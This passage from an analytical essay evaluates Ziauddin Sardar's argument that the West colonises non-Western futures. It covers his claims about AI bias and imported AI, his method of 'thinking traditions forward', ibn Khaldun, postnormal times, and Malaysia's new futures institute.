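That last question connects the article to his older complaint. Sardar expected AI systems to reproduce their makers' prejudices, and he gave examples. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within sixteen hours of its launch in 2016 because it had begun to produce racist and misogynistic remarks, and Google's photo app had labelled black people as gorillas the year before. He concluded that AI would eventually define every idea "in the image of its creators", and would define mystical understanding and other ways of knowing "out of existence". The examples show errors that embarrassed the companies, but they don't support a conclusion this broad. He would need evidence that people who use AI stop relying on other ways of knowing.

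His argument that only humans can have wisdom is also weak. He pointed out that researchers measure wisdom by asking people to judge who is wise, and inferred that wisdom must be a human attribute. This doesn't follow, because people can also judge the attributes of other animals, such as how fast a horse is.

He was also too confident that AI could never acquire tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a community and cannot fully put into words. He compared it to the ability to speak Urdu, and chatbots now converse in Urdu. They learned from what Urdu speakers had written rather than by living among them, so his distinction may still partly hold.

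The point about responsibility is stronger because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. A minister who follows excellent advice from an AI system still has to answer to the public for the result. Sardar did expect AI to help discover treatments for cancer and other diseases, and thought it might help people make better decisions.

### ChatGPT, superintelligence and imported AI

In their introduction to the 2024 Reader, Sardar and Miah wrote that the world was moving rapidly from basic algorithms to generative AI "and even machine superintelligence". They expected serious effects on jobs, education and medicine, and added that these technologies "could even pose a threat to human survival". They did not explain how the threat would arise. They also did not ask who had forecast superintelligence or what the forecast left out, questions Sardar had asked about technological forecasts in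 1997.

They said ChatGPT could compose songs and write code in an instant but had learned from human writing in an age that cared little for truth, and they thought the public would not mind its "high probability of incorrect answers". By late 2026 the best models could solve research-level problems in mathematics, although chatbots still got some everyday facts wrong.

As one reviewer presents it, the 2026 book by Sardar and Sarajkić shifts attention to countries that import their AI. Phar Kim Beng, a professor of ASEAN studies in Malaysia, reviewed the book for the Malay Mail in May 2026. He reported that Sardar and Sarajkić warn against the growing dominance of "external knowledge systems". Phar added that "major powers" largely design and control AI, and that societies which rely entirely on imported frameworks may lose the ability to think for themselves about the future. He called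 this "digital dependency", apparently his own label, and he applied it to South-East Asia and the Gulf. *Why the world must take futures studies seriously* (Phar, 2026) discusses the book again, for the Jakarta Post. The phrase "digital colonialism", which sounds more like Sardar, comes from the newspaper's summary of that article.

This kind of dependence is a more practical worry than the one about ways of knowing. If officials ask an imported chatbot to draft their country's scenarios, the scenarios may be good, but the staff who would otherwise have written them do not learn how to do it.

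### Whether accurate forecasts would answer him

Sardar often attacked forecasters for being wrong, an argument that weakens if their forecasts improve. Suppose someone in 2020 had predicted the abilities of today's AI models exactly. That would be good evidence that the forecaster understood how companies would use their money and chips. It would not show that other paths were unavailable, just as the 200,000 cars do not show that buses would have failed. Investors and governments chose what to fund, some of them because they believed the forecasts. An accurate forecast would also not show that the choice was fair to the people it affected, most of whom had no part in it.

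This answers a bad argument for inevitability, but it doesn't establish that a better path existed. Sardar would have to describe one and show that people could have taken it. What can be changed also depends on who is planning. Malaysia's government cannot stop laboratories in California or Beijing, so its planners may have to take the progress of AI abroad as given, but they can still decide what Malaysian schools and courts do with the results. They give up a real choice if they treat that use as inevitable too. Critics who treat every forecast as ideology, however, may leave a country unprepared for something it cannot prevent.

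China poses a different problem for Sardar, because he accuses the West of colonising the future. By late 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download and run were Chinese. Models such as DeepSeek and Kimi compete closely with American ones on coding tests.

Sardar had expected something like this in 1997, when he wrote that the next century belonged to Asia, "and India and China in particular", but that the most confident Asian countries were the least able to see their own power except in Western terms. He could therefore reply that Chinese laboratories are competing on Western terms. This may be correct, but it changes the meaning of "Western" from a part of the world to a set of aims. He would then have to say which aims those are and show that Chinese developers share them. Otherwise any Asian success could count as more evidence of Western control.

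Sardar's own 2020 article already described a case that did not fit his argument, China's use of cameras and automatic recognition to monitor its citizens on a mass scale. Yet he discussed only the West when he considered whose outlook AI would impose.

Phar's term "major powers" avoids the difficulty, since a Malaysian ministry that swapped an American model for a Chinese one would still depend on a foreign supplier. The ministry would depend less on the supplier if it could download the model, because its engineers could then retrain it on Malaysian material and keep running it if the supplier withdrew.

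## Sardar's alternatives and the objections to his case

Sardar wanted non-Western societies to have their own tools and their own ideas of where they were going. In his 1997 essay, he called the outlook "grim" unless they began to think concretely about the future and to fight over it. He asked researchers to spend less time on what will happen and more on how societies can create new options. He also wanted researchers to put each society's hopes into words and to involve citizens in shaping the future.

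Sardar wanted futures studies to be a movement that opposed the dominant politics and culture and resisted globalisation and straight-line forecasts. He did not want it to become an ordinary university discipline, because he thought "academic bureaucrats" would tame it. He also asked non-Western societies to start from their own traditions, because people who only resist Western futures let Western futurists choose the subject.

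### Thinking traditions forward

Sardar thought that Asian societies were learning to value their past but treated it as a store of lost ideals. He wanted them to "think traditions forward" by taking an old idea or institution and asking what it could become. Kulinich points out that this is more than recovering past traditions. Sardar had seen how recovery could go wrong, as people came to think of "alternative technology" as technology for the poor and tradition began to look like a way of opting out of the future.

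One of Sardar's examples is the trade network that merchants ran across the Indian Ocean before Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498. The South-East Asian archipelago was at its centre, and Europe was a minor, distant market. Sardar suggested that Asian countries could again grow by trading with one another, without reviving the ships or rulers of that period. A planner who started from this history would ask what Chennai and Surabaya could sell each other, as well as what both could sell to America. Sardar admitted that scholars had studied the idea too little to challenge official forecasts.

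He treated Islam in the same way. In their introduction to the Sardar Reader, Inayatullah and Boxwell explain that he wanted to keep the spirit and values of the Prophet's state in Medina rather than copy its every detail. He worked from ten Islamic concepts, including *adl* (social justice), *shura* (consultation) and *ijma* (consensus). He argued that *ijma* once meant the consensus of the people but came to mean the consensus of learned scholars. Applying *ijma* today might mean keeping the aim of popular consensus and designing institutions through which a country of millions could reach it.

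Sardar's method leaves a lot to whoever interprets the tradition. A conservative scholar could cite the same history in favour of rule by scholars, and Sardar would have to answer by appealing to justice or the public interest, not to the tradition's age. The method also needs an honest account of the past, which he did not always give. In another essay in the Reader, he wrote that Asia had never had a "high" or "low" culture, and pointed to Punjabi peasants who recite whole anthologies of poetry, but the history of caste makes his claim hard to believe.

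### Islamic futures and ibn Khaldun

*An Introduction to Islamic Futures* is the fullest attempt to put this into practice. According to its publisher, Sardar and Sarajkić set out to recover a Muslim tradition of studying futures that has been "buried in history". They read the Qur'an, the sayings of the Prophet and nine classical scholars for what they imply about the future. In his Malay Mail review, Phar says they present the Prophet's life as an example of leadership under uncertainty, in which he balanced continuity and change. They also argue that ordinary people already practise foresight whenever they worry about jobs or new technology.

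Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century historian born in Tunis, is one of the nine. He argued that dynasties rise through *asabiyya*, a group solidarity that is strongest among hardy people on the edges of settled society. Such a group conquers a city and grows used to luxury. The conquerors' grandchildren lose the solidarity, and a new group replaces them. He put the usual life of a dynasty at three generations, or about 120 years. A futures researcher could use this to ask, for example, what holds the people of a rich state together today and whether it would survive another generation of comfort, which someone projecting population and income figures could easily miss.

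Sardar used ibn Khaldun less carefully in 1997. He wrote that the West "must now decline" because its thousand-year cycle was ending, while India and China were beginning cycles that could last as long. This stretches a theory about dynasties to cover whole civilisations. It is also the kind of forecast he objected to in the same essay. To develop ibn Khaldun's theory, Sardar would have had to test it and drop whatever failed.

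### Polylogues and postnormal times

Sardar and Sarajkić want people to work out their futures through "polylogues", conversations among many cultures and disciplines in which each takes part on its own terms. If a coastal city were planning for rising seas, for example, engineers consulting residents would show them a plan for a sea wall and invite comments. A polylogue would go further by letting fishing families and religious scholars change the question, perhaps from how high to build the wall to which places the city must not lose.

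Sardar's theory of postnormal times describes the present as a period in which old assumptions fail before new ones have formed. In *Postnormal Times Revisited*, Sardar (2015) argues that today's problems are so closely connected that nobody can solve them one at a time. He draws on the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle that the more kinds of action a system can take, the more kinds of disturbance it can cope with. Sardar concludes that societies need many perspectives to get through postnormal times.

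Ashby's principle supports the weaker conclusion that diversity makes a useful answer more likely. A society needs responses that fit its problems, and ten perspectives don't help in a drought if none includes a way to save water. Even when someone has a useful answer, diversity doesn't make people in power more likely to listen.

Polylogues are also hard to reconcile with the 1997 essay. There Sardar wanted each culture to build its own futures studies from its own concepts. He expected the results to be partly incomprehensible to outsiders and welcomed this as a source of resistance. But a polylogue requires its participants to understand one another. Sardar could reply that the barrier is only partial, as his own explanations of *shura* and *ijma* in English suggest, but then it would also protect each culture from outsiders less than he hoped.

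### Who is to blame for "used futures"?

Inayatullah calls a future that people adopt from others a "used future", a term that *The Future as a Public Good* also uses. The term shifts some of the attention from the culture that exports a future to the people who accept it.

In Critical Muslim's *postnormal horizons*, Sardar recalls seeing this happen at a workshop in Istanbul, where he asked participants, mostly master's and doctoral students, to describe their city in twenty years' time. "Almost without fail", they repeated images from *Blade Runner*, *The Fifth Element* and *Star Trek*. This is the kind of evidence that his 1993 paper lacked, but it comes from one workshop without a comparison group. Students in London might have given the same answers, which would mean that Hollywood narrows Western imaginations too.

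Milojevic and Inayatullah (2003), in *Futures Dreaming*, found a similar pattern in fiction. They quoted the Japanese writer Koichi Yamano, who complained that his country's science fiction authors had moved into "a prefabricated house" of Anglo-American work. They saw "no conspiracy" behind Western dominance of the genre. One reason they gave is that some non-Western societies place their perfect age in the past, such as the time of the Prophet or the kingdom of Rama, and so have less need to invent one in the future. Sardar made a similar complaint in Five Books' *The best books on The Future of Islam*, where he said that Muslim societies dwell on past glories and feel fatalistic about the present.

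*Futures Dreaming* also describes an exception, a writer who imagined an original future while living under British rule. In *Sultana's Dream* (1905), Rokeya Sakhawat Hossain, from what is now Bangladesh, imagined a country that women govern through science and education while the men stay secluded at home. She was criticising the seclusion of women in her own society rather than colonial rule.

Sardar would reply that adoption itself results from domination. He wrote in 1997 that colonialism had "predisposed the colonised to think only in colonial terms". That is plausible for the Istanbul students, who grew up with other people's films, but it doesn't explain the seclusion Hossain attacked, which was older than British rule. Even where Sardar is right about the cause, Western futurists cannot supply the missing images without repeating the problem, so people at home have to create most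 of them.

### Are American futurists of one mind?

Andy Hines, who teaches foresight in Houston, thinks that Sardar's 1999 collection wrongly portrays all American futurists as either unaware of the dominant picture of the future or complicit in it. In his view, most of his American colleagues are keen advocates of alternative futures. He concedes that he mostly mixes with professionals, and that some popular futurists still promote a single future. He also agrees that the narrow vision the collection identified persists. He and his Houston colleagues use it as a "baseline", the future that would follow if present trends and plans continued, and then look for ways to move away from it.

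Older evidence supports Hines. *The Future as a Public Good* notes that Jim Dator was already writing about the colonisation of the future in 1975. His essay, "De-Colonizing the Future", described the future as the "last frontier" eighteen years before Sardar used the same phrase. The World Future Society published the essay, although Sardar later treated the society's publications as prime examples of the problem. Sardar added the focus on the non-West.

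Sardar's argument can hold even if American futurists disagree with one another. He could say that the picture of the future that gets funding and media coverage matters more, and that a professional who draws up four futures changes little if clients and newspapers remember only one. Hines's own account of the baseline supports this. But to argue this, Sardar would have to give up his blanket judgements, such as his 1997 remark that few movements in American social science had been "so utterly shallow and xenophobic".

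### Acceptable borrowing

Sardar's criticism of Capra and Schumacher left it unclear whether anyone could borrow from another culture without committing the More syndrome. The work of al-Biruni, an eleventh-century Muslim scholar who wrote a classic study of India, suggests an answer. Inayatullah and Boxwell say that Sardar models himself on al-Biruni, who learned Sanskrit, quoted Indian texts at length, and set out what Hindus believed before comparing it with Greek thought. He did this while attached to the court of Mahmud of Ghazni, whose armies were raiding India, so unequal power does not rule out fair study. Al-Biruni learned the tradition from its own texts, which Sardar thought Capra had not done.

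People also borrow from the West. In *Futures of the Ummah*, Inayatullah examined *The Limits to Growth* and other global models, asking what they left out, whom they favoured, and what the Islamic world could learn from them. Sardar himself took "incommensurability", his word for the barrier between cultures' ideas of the future, from the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn. His term "postnormal" comes from the "postnormal science" of Jerry Ravetz and Silvio Funtowicz, which deals with urgent decisions where facts are uncertain and values are in dispute.

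Sardar could defend his own use of Western thinkers by saying that borrowing from the powerful does less harm. Nobody will forget Kuhn because a British-Pakistani writer has used his work, whereas a Western bestseller on Eastern mysticism may become the version everyone reads, even in Asia. This is a fair point about borrowed versions replacing the originals, but it does not address distortion, since a borrower can misread Kuhn as easily as Nagarjuna.

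### Is postnormal times a Western theory?

Rakesh Kapoor objected in 2011 to Sardar's idea of "postnormal times", a period in which the old "normal" is collapsing. He wrote that the world looks very different to someone in New Delhi. Modernity has barely reached large parts of India, and many villages lack electricity, clean water and health care. It is hard to see how a place that never had the old "normal" could be living through its collapse.

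Sardar replied that the theory was neither Western nor Eastern and described the present era. He called a neat division between East and West "dangerous and absurd", and pointed out that India could not escape financial shocks or climate change. He granted that postnormal conditions spread unevenly and had not reached every part of the world. Any part could become postnormal, he wrote, depending on whether a system had enough networks, complexity, positive feedback and contradictions.

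These conditions are the best part of his answer because they give critics something to check, although he doesn't say how much of each is enough. The rest is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. He had distrusted Western futurists who presented their own concerns as a description of the whole world, and his 1993 paper relied on the division he now called absurd. He could have said that where a theory was developed doesn't settle whether it is true of rural India, but Western futurists could use the same defence.

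### Malaysia as a test

A government or an elite might also colonise the future of its own citizens. *The Future as a Public Good* describes colonisation of the future as happening within countries as well as between them. It counts research centres in the BRICS countries, a group that includes China and India, among those that dominate the production of images of the future.

Sardar's older explanation was that departing colonial powers had left behind westernised elites who were out of touch with ordinary people. This explanation would not help him recognise an elite that appealed to local tradition. By 2015 he had broadened it, writing that the East now operated the ideas behind Western imperialism "within itself, by itself".

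The Malaysian government's support for his work is a good test. On 5 February 2025, the International Islamic University Malaysia opened an International Institute of Futures Studies, with Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim present. Islamonweb's *A Launch for the Ages* reports that Anwar spoke about the Algerian philosopher Malik Bennabi, who used the word "colonizability" for the outlook that leaves a society open to domination even after its colonisers leave. Anwar warned against absorbing foreign ideas uncritically. The institute later co-published *An Introduction to Islamic Futures*, and Phar reports that Anwar launched and endorsed the book in April 2026. In September he opened a conference on the future at the same university. Astro Awani's *Kemajuan teknologi mesti berpaksikan etika, nilai* (2026) reports that he called there for a more holistic study of the future, based on the Islamic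 intellectual tradition.

Sardar wanted futures studies to oppose the dominant politics of its time, which may be difficult for an institute with such close ties to a prime minister. More than a third of Malaysians are not Muslim, and planners who drew only on Islamic sources could leave them with a future that others had chosen. Much of the praise also comes from insiders. Phar teaches at the university, and so does the person who wrote Islamonweb's account.

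None of this shows that the government has imposed a future on anyone. Anwar also said that development should be inclusive and centred on the people, and Phar says that Sardar and Sarajkić do not present their ethics as exclusive to Muslims. The prime minister's support may simply have led officials to consider ideas they used to ignore. Better evidence would be whether the institute publishes work that embarrasses the government, and whether Buddhist, Christian, Hindu and Indigenous Malaysians help choose the questions it studies. Sardar's complaint about Vision 2020 could also apply to a plan that officials wrote in Islamic terms, if local people again had no say in it.

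### Decolonial research on futures

Later researchers have developed Sardar's idea, in one case by borrowing the concept of a public good from economics. A good is public if people cannot keep others from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. *The Future as a Public Good* argues that the future is a public good because everyone can imagine one. Experts turn it into a "club good" when they demand credentials or make their methods too specialised for outsiders, and into a private good when they charge for it. The comparison works better for imagining futures than for choosing between them, because the people of a city can imagine twenty transport systems but can only pay for one or two.

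The same article gives the examples of Western-led futures work abroad that Sardar lacked. In 1994, Western experts led the OECD and the Club du Sahel, a group of mostly Western countries, in preparing a vision of West Africa in 2020. From the early 1990s, the United Nations Development Programme trained civil servants from more than five West African countries to write scenarios covering up to twenty years. African teams later led some of this work and made it more participatory, although the methods remained mainly northern.

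*The Future as a Public Good* also states that non-African organisations still produce most of the recent publications on the future of African farming, health and technology. It gives no figures for this and no count of who writes in futures journals, the natural follow-up to Sardar's 1993 survey.

Its proposed remedy is participatory action research, in which members of a community work as researchers rather than subjects. They choose the problem, decide who will own the results, act on what they learn, and then revise their ideas. Researchers elsewhere have used photography, theatre and digital storytelling for this. In futures work, a farmers' association, for example, would lead the effort to imagine what its district could become and use the results to decide what to do now. The proposal is conceptual and includes no field tests, and it acknowledges that outside funders and researchers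 can bring the old hierarchy back.

It also cites warnings that "futures literacy", skill in using ideas about the future, could become a new orthodoxy. In *Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times*, Sardar, Serra and Jordan hope Muslim societies can use this same skill to "rescue" and decolonise their futures. Much would depend on whether people who took a course in futures literacy could reject the teacher's methods and still get funding for their own.
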